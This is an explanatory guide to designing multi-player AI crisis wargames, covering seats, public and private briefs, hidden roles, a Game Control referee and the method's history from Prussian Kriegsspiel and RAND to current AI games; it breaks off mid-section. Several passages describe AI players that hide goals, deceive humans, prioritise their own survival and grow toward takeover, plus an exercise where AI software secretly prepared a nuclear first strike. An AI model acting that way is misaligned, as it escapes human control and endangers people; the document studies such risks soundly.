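# How to structure a multi-player AI crisis wargame with public seats, hidden roles and a Game Control referee

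## What is a crisis wargame, and how did it come to be used for AI?

A crisis wargame is an exercise in which people in assigned roles make decisions in a fictional crisis and face the consequences of one another's choices. Armies have trained officers with wargames for some two hundred years. In the 1950s political scientists applied the method to diplomacy under the threat of nuclear war, and since 2017 researchers, think tanks and AI companies have used it to rehearse crises that advanced AI could cause. Players might take the roles of the US president, the Chinese leadership and the heads of rival AI laboratories, and some designs add a player for the AI itself. Everyone knows who plays each role, but a player's goals, knowledge and secret orders can stay hidden from the other players, with a neutral referee keeping track of them.

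A written scenario's author decides what happens in it, but nobody has that control in a wargame. For example, the head of a laboratory can mislead the president, and another player can wreck both their plans for reasons neither has guessed.

### The parts of a game

An invented game illustrates the parts of a crisis wargame. In it, an intruder has copied the newest model of a leading American AI laboratory, and most of the players do not know it yet.

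A *seat* is a position in the game that all players know about, held by one player or a team. In the invented game, one player is the US president, another is the laboratory's chief executive, and a team of three is the Chinese government. Because seats are public, the chief executive knows which player to approach when she wants federal help.

Every player receives the *public brief*, which describes the scenario and the seats. In the example, everyone reads that the laboratory took its newest model offline on Monday and gave no reason. They also read that the president can order an inspection and that the laboratory can fight the order in court.

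A *private brief* goes to one seat only and contains that seat's goals, its secret facts and the pressures on it. The chief executive learns from her brief that the theft happened and that her goal is to keep the company independent. The president's brief contains neither fact, only a warning that a foreign intelligence service has just bought an unusual amount of computing power. A seat's *hidden role* is the part of its identity, goals or knowledge that other players do not know.

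*Game Control* is the neutral referee, one person or a team, who keeps track of the true state of the game, passes private information to players and decides outcomes. For example, the chief executive hands Game Control a note asking whether the intruder is still inside her network. Game Control knows, but replies that her engineers need until the next round to find out.

An *inject* is new information or an event that Game Control introduces during play, to everyone or to one seat. For example, at the start of the second round Game Control reads a news report that payments have stopped at three banks. It then gives the chief executive alone a letter in which her board tells her to go public tonight or resign. Because the other seats cannot see the letter, it is also a *hidden pressure*.

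*Adjudication* is how Game Control decides whether an action succeeds and what follows from it. For example, the president orders a cyberattack to delete the stolen copy from a server abroad. Game Control judges the intelligence good and the defences strong, rolls a die, and rules that the attack destroys the server but misses a backup.

In the *debrief* after play, the players reveal their secrets and examine what happened and why. The chief executive admits that she knew of the theft from the start. The president explains that he took her silence as a sign of innocence and spent two rounds investigating the wrong company.

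### Four kinds of exercise

Designers use several names for exercises like this. The most useful way to tell them apart is by who decides what happens and how many people take part.

| Exercise | Who decides outcomes | How many play |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | One or a few facilitators, by judgement and sometimes with dice; in the loosest versions nobody does, and the group only talks through its response | Usually from four people to a few dozen, for some hours |
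| Matrix game | The players' arguments: one player states an action and reasons why it should work, others give reasons why it should not, and a facilitator weighs them or sets the odds for a die roll | Around half a dozen sides of one or a few people each |
| Megagame | A team of referees, each responsible for a region or a subject | Several dozen to a few hundred, in teams |
| Computer simulation | A program | Several people, one, or none |

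The categories overlap. A facilitator can use the matrix method to settle a single disputed move in a tabletop exercise, and one game can exist in several formats. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise. A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, an overview from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where the game began. The overview also lists an online version, a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

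The question of who decides has caused more argument than the other one. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, describe the complaint against each extreme. Critics deny that free-form games are science because nobody can replicate them, while rigid rules normally exclude any line of play that the designer left out. Their compromise was a computer game for one person with "quasi-rigid" rules. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, described a RAND project that automated the whole political-military wargame, including the decision-makers. The advantage of machine players was that the reasons for their actions were explicit and reproducible, so analysts could argue about them. But such a program could rule only on moves its programmers had foreseen, and in a crisis over a new technology, unforeseen moves are much of what a designer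 hopes to see. That is a good reason to keep a human referee, although two runs of the same game will then differ.

### From the Prussian map table to RAND

The wargame referee came from the Prussian army. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) dates Prussian wargaming to the late eighteenth century. Lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz's Kriegsspiel, the version with an umpire at its centre, appeared in 1824. Reisswitz kept the two sides apart. Each wrote orders to the umpire, who moved the troops on a map, worked out losses from dice and tables, and showed each side only what its own soldiers could have seen. This secrecy required a referee because someone had to see both sides' pieces.

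The tables made play slow, and in 1876 the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping them and letting an experienced umpire judge what would happen. Most AI crisis games descend from this "free" Kriegsspiel. In *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a lecture at the US Army War College, the MIT political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield compared the new political games to the free war game and contrasted both with the older type and its elaborate rule books. The lecture also shows that Americans did not invent political games. German officers held yearly political-military games from the early 1930s with politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry, including one on how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. Japanese planners gamed the coming attack on the United States in the summer of 1941.

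The American version grew out of a dispute at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history drawn from RAND's archives, describes two rival games, both called "Cold War Game". RAND's mathematicians built theirs first. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and fixed rules determined the consequences of every move. If neither the attacker nor the target had been hit the year before, the target of a hydrogen-bomb attack lost half its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Everyone could see everyone else's boards. Staff of RAND's systems research laboratory objected that this left the referees unable to control what each player learned.

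The social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959), the best-known account by the game's designers, notes that all the players had spent time in the country whose government they represented. The teams included American, Soviet and Western European ones. No rule book limited their moves, though the referees could reject a move as unreasonable given a country's history or its actual weapons. Teams submitted moves secretly to the referees, who could leak all or part of a move to the other side, or leak false information. A separate "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as the death of a leader, a famine, a riot or an invention. Most teams had to act as they thought their governments would, but the American team could try any strategy it judged best.

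RAND's social scientists played this game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each and mostly tested the design. The third ran half-time for four weeks. For the fourth, three senior foreign service officers joined the RAND specialists, and the thirteen team members spent nearly all their working hours on it for a month.

In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any round of the social scientists' game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this restraint to the game's realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled that colleagues who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders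 they had criticised.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it. The games differed in their players, length, secrecy and rules, and according to the history, nobody knows for certain why the mathematicians' players were so ready to launch. A simpler possible explanation is that teams told to behave as their governments probably would, in a decade when no government had used the bomb, were in effect instructed to show restraint. The safer lesson for a designer today is that a game's format can push players towards war or away from it before they make any choices.

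MIT took up the method within two years. At Endicott House in the autumn of 1958, senior scholars and officials spent three days on a crisis that began with a coup against the regime in Poland. The organisers used ten teams because they expected the crisis to reach the United Nations and wanted players for Africa, Asia and Latin America. RAND had used only two or three, and its referees had improvised the rest of the world. Bloomfield concluded from the game that a crisis on the line between the blocs need not end in fighting if the teams faithfully imitate their governments. He also reported that the rooms were too close together, so players acting as foreign ministers walked from one capital to the next in minutes. MIT now gives Bloomfield and his colleagues much of the credit for modern wargaming method, citing a study by the political scientist Reid Pauly, though Bloomfield himself credited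 RAND.

People disagreed from the start about what the games were good for. RAND's summary of Goldhamer and Speier lists education, testing strategies before they are tried in real events, and finding questions for further research. Bloomfield considered the educational use proven and the rest doubtful, especially prediction. He did cite some striking successes. Players in RAND's 1956 game had foreseen a withdrawal of small Soviet contingents from Germany and a split in NATO over the use of force against Nasser's Egypt. MIT students anticipated the 1958 revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, though their own umpires had questioned whether it was plausible. But he didn't count the failed predictions, so the successes are weak evidence of how often such games are right.

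### AI enters the games

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took part in a role-play about the future of AI with three participants. By CSER's account it "did not end well", but it gave him the idea for what became Intelligence Rising.

Avin and his collaborators began running that game in 2018 as free-form role-play. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the results depended on the facilitator's picture of the world. By early 2020 they had held more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 people. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a five-day workshop in the late summer of 2019 produced the first complete structured version, and testing of an online version began in April 2020. In-person play resumed in 2022, the same year that a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game. The move to fixed roles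 and rules repeated the RAND quarrel on a smaller scale. Structure made sessions more consistent and let less expert facilitators run them, but it gave players somewhat less freedom.

Other organisations followed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario. In its game, a player takes the part of the AI systems. RAND also returned to the field. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) has run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and academics, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control covers a narrower set of 26 games, run between June 2025 and February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios, including a cyber surprise and an energy crisis on the Korean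 peninsula, and asked players for immediate and longer-term responses.

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that by October 2026 executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately gaming out the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes worst-case planning and a push to educate members of Congress but does not mention opposing seats, private briefs or a referee, so the companies may be holding structured discussions rather than wargames in the sense used here.

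### When a role-play suits the problem

A game costs a good deal of expert time, and many questions about AI do not need one. Avin and colleagues take their test from Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy. He held that role-play belongs where the stakes justify the investment and the problem is too complex for standard decision procedures, and he gave three conditions:

1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
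2. The choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

Avin and colleagues add, drawing on Armstrong's comparison of forecasting methods, that large changes should be likely and the decision-makers should be in conflict. If only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases. Without conflict, they argue, players lack the friction that pushes them towards ideas none of them would have had alone.

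A laboratory that wants to know how quickly its engineers can shut down a misbehaving model will learn more from a timed drill than from a game, because its question fails most of these conditions. The theft in the invented game meets them all. The outcome depends on what the chief executive, the president and Beijing each do about the others, nobody has a settled list of their options, and companies and agencies with opposed interests would have to cooperate within days.

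## Who should have a seat, and what should everyone know about it?

An actor should have a seat if it has a decision to make in every round and enough power for that decision to change what others do. If it fails either test, Game Control can play it instead. In the invented game about the stolen model, for example, payments stop at three banks in the second round. A bank could matter a great deal in that crisis, but a player cast as its chief executive would have little to do. She would decide once whether to reopen, ask Washington for help, and then wait.

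An actor can be important in the real world and still be a poor choice for a seat. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer who had just playtested an AI megagame in Berkeley, considers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The essay calls TSMC vital but doubts that it would be interesting to play, because its only goals would be to build chips, perhaps expand abroad and "not get blown up by China". The referees might run it instead. A designer can check any candidate by listing the choice it would face in each round. If the list ends after round one, Game Control should run the actor.

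### Three published casts

Intelligence Rising normally has four teams. One plays the United States, one plays China, and the other two play technology companies, which have included Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. Most teams have two or three players, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the organisers can add another technology company when more people turn up.

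Avin and colleagues describe an early version for exactly eight players, with two named offices in each team. China had a president and a minister of national defence, the United States had a president and a secretary of defense, and Tencent and Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Before choosing these roles, the designers had decided to study how relations between the two leading AI powers affect the technologies that get built, and how far a state will pay for the damage its corporate champions cause. Two states with one company each is about the smallest cast for studying both questions.

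In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon playing the AI Futures Project's exercise. A dozen people sat around a conference table. Different people played the US president and his chief of staff, one man represented the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each character had some influence over AI development, and the players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

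The technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame, the megagame that the essay's author tried in Berkeley. It had to be quick to teach because Phoenix was about to present it to AI executives at a conference. About 40 people played three rounds. Three-person teams represented actors such as OpenAI and the US government, as well as "The Public" and "Capital", the institutional investors who fund the industry.

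| Game | Players | Seats | Who plays the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 | US and Chinese governments, two technology companies | Nobody; AI is a technology that the teams develop |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | About 12 | Include the US president, his chief of staff and the AI safety community | One player |
| The Endgame | About 40 | Include the US and Chinese governments, AI companies, Capital and The Public | A team of three |

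### Seats with too little to do

Over their first 30 games, the designers of Intelligence Rising tried a wide range of roles, including health ministries, weapons companies, advocacy groups and the United Nations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that actors that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over it could take very few actions. These actors tended not to change the course of the game much.

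The Endgame had the same problem. An earlier version had a European Union team, whose players found little to do, and Phoenix dropped the team. The Public did little better. According to the essay, its three players spent two rounds grumbling and being anxious, then tried to launch a coup against the US government, but the game ended before anyone resolved the attempt.

These failures are good evidence about game design but not about the world. In a free-form game, a facilitator who believes that laboratories and great powers have all the power will produce a game in which nobody else matters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that extra actors would make only a marginal difference in reality too, but they still recommend a wargame with many more of them when resources allow. One of their own free-form games in Cambridge had just three players, as the presidents of the United States, China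 and the EU, so the EU president was one of only two people each of the others could bargain with.

The Endgame also had no resource system, so the EU team held no resources that others needed. A designer who wants Europe in the game can give it something to withhold, such as the power to shut an AI model out of its market or to stop sales of the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. Once the other players know about that power, they have a reason to talk to the European team.

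The essay cautions that a cast with only two states "perhaps presupposes conflict between them", and favours a small community of major powers whose alliances can shift, with Russia and the Gulf states among the candidates. The objection seems right, at least for any game whose organisers want to learn how likely conflict is. With only two states, each side's gain easily looks like the other's loss, and no third government can mediate or threaten to change sides. That is acceptable in a training session on managing a confrontation. But if organisers count how often Washington and Beijing fight in such games, the result partly reflects the choice to seat only two states. Running the same scenario with and without a strong third state would show how much that choice matters.

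A game can instead represent only one government. In one of its AGI exercises, RAND seated every player on the US Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that handles national security questions, with a simulated National Security Advisor in the lead. This lets organisers watch how officials argue about an emergency, but the organisers have to decide China's moves themselves, so no rival player can surprise them.

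Another objection is that the game leaves out the people who live with the results. Avin and colleagues admit that their game takes the standpoint of powerful actors and omits marginalised ones. They believe role-play could be adapted to include them, but offer no design for this in the same pages. The Endgame's Public was an attempt, and the essay's author thinks it failed because three people cannot stand in for a population. Spectators could fill that role instead, voting in elections and forming start-ups or protest movements. Alternatively, individual players could lead labour, human rights or anti-AI groups, with power over sets of people.

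Single-player roles can work in a game of teams. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour megagame called Age of Intelligence in December 2024 with thirty students and staff. It had five teams of states and technology companies, plus an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. A journalist easily passes both tests for a seat, since the player has something to publish every round and the other players dread publication. In the older megagame Watch the Skies!, one player runs the world's news network and writes hourly bulletins from interviews, which also saves the referees from announcing everything themselves. An activist needs more help from the designer, because she can only ask powerful people to behave better unless she can call a strike, sue or swing an election.

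A game's list of seats can also go out of date. The designers of Intelligence Rising chose Microsoft mainly for its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, and assumed the partnership would last. Outside start-ups entered the game only as shock events. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues called this a limitation, because small start-ups were producing the most innovative systems. In 2025, Axios named OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that players represent.

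### One player or a team

A player who runs a superpower alone can decide quickly, but her temperament then determines its foreign policy. A team has to argue before it acts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were often more creative in person, where debate among teammates produced actions that were harder to get in video chat rooms. But time spent reaching agreement within a team leaves less time to negotiate with others.

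Giving each teammate an office makes arguments within the team more realistic, because a defence secretary and a president want different things. It also lets players form alliances across teams. In the eight-role version of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues saw stable coalitions between the heads of AI labs, which could not have happened if each company had been a single seat. The essay on The Endgame also recommends fixed jobs, with a company's chief executive allocating resources, its technology chief training models, and its operations chief dealing with other companies.

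But some groups should not share a seat. The three players on Capital shared one pool of money, but according to the essay, investors don't behave like that. One might sell Google shares to invest in OpenAI, while another, with less money, cares only about military AI. The essay suggests letting each investor buy stakes in companies and gain some control over what those companies do. A sensible rule is to put players in one seat if the people they represent make decisions together, and to separate them if those people compete.

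### What goes into the public brief

The public brief should tell players what each seat can do, what it has, what it is known to want and how it stands with the others. For three seats in the game about the stolen model, it might look like this:

| | US president | Laboratory's chief executive | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can order an inspection of any American laboratory; needs Congress to take one over | Decides which models to train, release or withdraw; can fight an inspection in court | Can give orders to Chinese companies and restrict exports |
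| Resources | Intelligence agencies, cyber forces, an emergency fund | Two data centres and cash for one year | A large state research programme, short of advanced chips |
| Known goals | Re-election next autumn | To release a new model before rivals do | To match American laboratories by 2030 |
| Relations | In trade talks with Beijing | Sells software to the Pentagon | Suspects that Washington will tighten chip controls |

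The entry for authority should include its limits. In Contrary Research's game, which uses the setting of AI 2027, the US government's team-only brief lists its powers, including regulating AI, controlling chip exports and deploying the armed forces. It also lists voters, lobbying by the laboratories the government wants to regulate, and a slow bureaucracy as constraints. Anyone who negotiates with the government needs to know these powers and constraints, so they belong in the public brief, even if each team's four private scores stay secret.

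Players of The Endgame had no such guide. A team could declare that it was releasing a model or launching a cyberattack, but nobody knew what the game master would allow. For example, it was unclear whether a company could build chip factories in the Texan desert and do something else in the same round. The essay suggests limiting actions with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Intelligence Rising gives each team numbers for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), cyber power and budget, and a separate allowance for AI research. A short list is probably enough if players can see roughly which actions a rival has the resources to take.

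An actor's known goals are the ones a well-informed newspaper reader would attribute to it. Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, publishes character briefs for all eight seats in its game *No Man's Land*. Five are heads of invented AI companies, and the others are a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. The founder of DarkLark, for example, grew up in embassies, cares about the mission of the National Security Agency and has some of the best experience in selling to the government. The brief also says that AI is expensive to develop and the money is in the private sector, so the other seven players know where DarkLark is weak.

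No player controls the president in *No Man's Land*. He is a television comedian who won office by promising to replace every federal employee with AI, and the comedian Jared Logan played him for the game's first audience in February 2024. Keeping the role away from players helps because his pledge stays public and fixed, so all eight players have to deal with the same demand.

Contracts, alliances and debts belong in the public brief because a player cannot exploit or betray a partnership she has never heard of. The brief's wording also matters. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had been told to play. If the brief calls a laboratory "well equipped", its chief executive and the president will probably picture different things. They are less likely to do so if the brief states how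 many chips the laboratory has.

### Players who don't know the job

Even a good brief cannot give a policy student the knowledge and experience of a head of state. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but the researchers could not assume the same for technology chief executives or heads of AI labs. The game worked better for everyone when players already knew more about AI and how people make decisions about it.

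Intelligence Rising's players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than the Chinese government or Chinese companies, though the facilitators were not sure that more confident play was more accurate. Even American players struggled when an election in the game changed the president's party and they had to switch sides from one turn to the next. RAND's social scientists had avoided much of this problem by casting people with first-hand knowledge of the countries. If nobody on an AI game's Chinese team has worked on China, the game shows how Westerners imagine Beijing, and its organisers should describe it that way.

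Preparation can close some of the gap. In some of the early games, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role. In others, players did their own background reading. The eight-role version supplied a sheet for each organisation and each character. To discourage both timid and far-fetched play, Avin and colleagues also gave players a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has a 10 per cent chance of doing. An inexperienced player may not be able to judge those odds, but the rule at least allows her to do something unusual.

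### Casting the AI

No player has experience being a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Intelligence Rising avoids this problem by having no AI seat. The teams develop AI as a technology, and a dice roll determines whether the most advanced system is safe. That suits a game about states and companies, but it leaves out an AI that bargains with humans or lies to them.

The Endgame had a three-person AI team, but playtesters disagreed about what it represented. Some thought the team was an AI acting for itself, while others thought it was a group of human criminals using powerful AI models whose safeguards they had removed. The essay suggests assigning the criminals to The Public and reserving the AI seat for AI.

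A harder choice is whether to cast one AI or several. A company can run many copies of one model, and copies with different instructions may work against each other. Rival companies' models may differ even more. Many people would want the game to explore whether these AIs would cooperate, but a single player who controls them all makes them cooperate perfectly. A game can't seat thousands of AIs, but it may not need to, because a few companies own most of the computing power that advanced AI runs on. One AI player for each leading laboratory would cover much of the danger, and Game Control could play the remaining AIs. If only one player is available, she can keep a list of AI systems with different goals and act for each in turn.

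A human player also cannot match the abilities of a superintelligence. In the AI Futures exercise, each half-hour round covers a few months, during which the AI grows more capable but its player does not. Adler, who played the AI, said his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The essay on The Endgame suggests building the AI's growth into the rules. The AI's players would start as little more than spectators. As the laboratories released better models, these players would gain the power to launch cyberattacks, persuade people, and control money, computers and eventually military units, until they were virtually unstoppable. A reader of the essay proposed letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could do far more at once than any human team. Alternatively, the AI's player could name an aim, such as getting into a bank's network, and Game Control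 could supply a method the player could not have thought of.

Each of these fixes lets the designer or referee, rather than the player, decide how capable the AI is. An AI team that wins at the highest level therefore wins largely because of the rules, and a loss by a human playing the AI is weak evidence that people could contain a real AI.

Organisers could also give the seat to an AI system. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO crisis game in which an AI system played the adversary. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and five turns covered about a day. The AI received incomplete information, as the human players did, and the organisers recorded everything it produced. However, it was playing a human adversary. A present-day system playing a far more capable AI would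 have much the same difficulty as Adler, though it could at least respond faster.

No matter who plays the AI, the public brief should state which systems the seat covers, who owns the computers they run on, and what their developers have announced about their abilities. The other players can then debate whether to trust the AI rather than what it is.

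## What should be hidden, and how does hiding it change play?

A designer can hide goals, facts about the game world, or actions. In the invented game about the stolen model, the chief executive's aim of keeping her company independent is a hidden goal, and the theft is a hidden fact. If she secretly orders her engineers to rebuild the model at a second site, that order is a hidden action.

A secret is worth including if another player could discover it and would decide differently as a result. The president would act differently if he knew about the theft, and he can order an inspection. A secret plan for the chief executive to run for governor in ten years isn't worth including, because no other player could discover it or would change course because of it, and Game Control would have one more thing to remember.

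### Hidden goals

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries commissioned a game with hidden goals, intended for student players, for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *REAIM War Game*, by De Nooijer and Stolk, describes eight factions: two fictional states, two companies, a bloc of non-governmental organisations, a drug cartel, an insurgent movement and a gang of cybercriminals. Each faction receives an objective that the others cannot see, and objectives differ between factions.

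Secrecy would achieve little if every faction had the same goal, such as gaining the most territory, because each player could work out her rivals' goals from her own brief. In the REAIM game, factions can trade money, share AI capabilities and agree to stay out of each other's areas, but they have to negotiate these deals without knowing what the other side needs. Two factions may want things they could easily exchange, but the first to reveal what it wants may get worse terms.

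The rules can also leak a secret goal. A REAIM faction can earn more money as it gets closer to its objective, so a rival who notices the extra money has a clue. Such leaks are useful because otherwise only a confession or a lucky guess would reveal the goal before the debrief.

The AI Futures Project's exercise leaves the AI's goal to chance. Adler, who played the AI, started by rolling dice to determine its values. He got a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The dice represent a real uncertainty, since the designers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

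Rolling dice for the AI's values keeps returning players from knowing them in advance, as they would if the brief made the AI hostile in every session. The president then has to consider that the AI may be telling the truth when it offers to help. A designer who wants the roll to set a hidden goal should show the result only to the AI's player and Game Control. The public brief can still give everyone the odds.

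### Hidden facts

Harvard's Red Horizon exercise assigns up to 70 people to American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams, each with a confidential briefing. According to *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, the monitor that tracked US forces crashed during the 2018 exercise while negotiations with China and Russia were going quietly. When an analyst restarted the system, the American team discovered that AI software had taken over its side and, unsuspected by the other teams, was preparing a nuclear first strike on both countries because its goal was to win.

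The players had 50 seconds on the screen's clock. They could not recall missiles after launch, so the specialist who ran their computer systems cancelled every weapon by hand, region by region, and finished with about five seconds left. The other three teams learned of this only in the final debrief.

The essay attributes the takeover to a software crash, so it may well have been an accident and not a planned inject. One American player called it terrifying, but it didn't change how the other teams played. During the countdown, the American players asked whether the Russians and Chinese could see the launch preparations, and how to signal that the preparations were an error. Both are good questions for a crisis game, but 50 seconds was too short to explore either. A designer reusing the incident could let Russian satellites spot the American submarines surfacing, then give the American team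 a full round to decide what to tell Moscow.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a similar secret into a game for AI players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Whenever a leader chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make it one to three steps more severe. Only that leader knew it was an accident, and could either admit the mistake in a public statement or leave the opponent guessing. In two games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war and the opponent saw only the attack.

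This secret works better than the one in Red Horizon because it gives both sides something to decide. The leader who had the accident must decide whether to admit it, knowing that a leader who had acted deliberately would also claim it was an accident, and the opponent must decide whether to believe the claim.

Game Control can also keep a fact from every player, such as whether the intruder is still in the chief executive's network. The chief executive then has a secret to protect and a question to investigate, so she has more to do than if she knew everything about the break-in.

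### Hidden actions

In the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, teams chose their actions each turn without seeing each other's. The facilitator then resolved them all together, so every action was secret for a few minutes. A team could also keep a policy action or its spending on AI research secret for longer, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the facilitator resolved these privately.

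The short secrecy makes players predict their rivals' actions, while the longer kind makes them investigate actions already taken. Investigators had one clue from the rules, which allowed each team only two policy actions per turn, so a team that announced just one might have used the other in secret.

In the REAIM game, everyone can see the type and origin of each military unit on the map, but players note its AI capabilities on the back of the card. A player who wants to cite a capability when arguing that an action should succeed has to turn the card over. She can also keep it hidden, accepting worse odds now to save the surprise for later.

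In the same game's cyberspace, attacks are public but the attacker's identity is secret. Teams write down their orders, and the facilitators read them aloud and carry them out without naming the sender. Players can discuss each order before its result is known, so they can argue about who is behind an attack while it is happening. A serious failure or a target's defences may expose the sender.

Designers should check that their rules don't reveal an action they meant to hide. In the REAIM game, a faction's chance of developing an AI capability rises by ten percentage points for each other faction that already has it, up to 80 per cent. If Game Control announces the odds and they are better than expected, the player learns that a rival already has the capability. Game Control can prevent this by rolling the die without stating the odds.

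### What a clue reveals

Players seldom see a secret directly, so they have to judge how much they can infer from a clue. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the conclusion a careful rival should reach.

Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an American laboratory is running a secret project. It then learns that the laboratory is hiring unusually many engineers. For illustration, say that a laboratory with a secret project would show such a surge 60 per cent of the time, and a laboratory without one 20 per cent of the time. Then:

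P(project, given the surge) = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56 per cent

Of 100 such laboratories, 30 have a secret project, and 18 of those show a hiring surge. Of the other 70, 14 also show one. So 18 of the 32 laboratories with a surge have a secret project. If Beijing sees a surge, it has reason to think a secret project more likely than not, but if it accuses the laboratory on this evidence, it will be wrong 44 per cent of the time. If it looks for a surge and finds none, its estimate of the chance of a secret project should fall to about 18 per cent.

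Changing the assumptions shows what the designer and the players can influence:

| Belief before the surge | Chance of a surge with a project | Chance of a surge without one | Belief after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 70% | 60% | 20% | 88% |

Beijing learns nothing from a surge that is equally common with and without a project, but can be certain of the project if such a surge never happens without one. Most useful clues fall between these extremes. Designers also need to count the clues, because a second independent clue as strong as the first would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of a project from 56 to 79 per cent. If the secret is meant to last several rounds, Game Control can't release a clue that strong every round.

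The fourth row shows the effect of bluffing. If laboratories with nothing to hide sometimes stage a hiring surge to worry their rivals, a real surge becomes weaker evidence. The last row shows a problem specific to games, which is that players know designers like secrets and so may begin far more suspicious than a real government would. Running some sessions in which the laboratory has no secret project, and telling players that such sessions exist, should make their suspicion more realistic.

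Few players will do this arithmetic, and a suspicion can also change how they look for evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2006), describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people interrogated suspects about a staged theft of $100. The researchers told some interrogators that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and told others 20 per cent. This strongly affected whom the interrogators believed guilty. The interrogators also reported pressing harder on suspects who were innocent.

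Other people then listened to recordings of the interviews and judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, compared with 30 per cent when the interrogator had expected innocence. That difference is weak evidence because it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

A private warning to the president could have the same effect as the 80 per cent figure. He would question the chief executive harder, and an honest denial could look evasive. If a designer wants him to weigh the evidence fairly, the warning should come with some indication of how often such warnings are right.

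### When to hand out the private briefs

The 1961 forecasting experiment suggested that a role changes how people read shared facts. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether it matters when people learn their role. Participants negotiated in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same material.

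Before bargaining, each participant wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Autor describes the rules:

1. Both sides submitted bids at the same moment every five minutes.
2. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint.
3. If they did not, each side owed $5,000 in legal fees and the bargaining continued.
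4. If there was still no agreement after the sixth round, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, so delay cost both players something.

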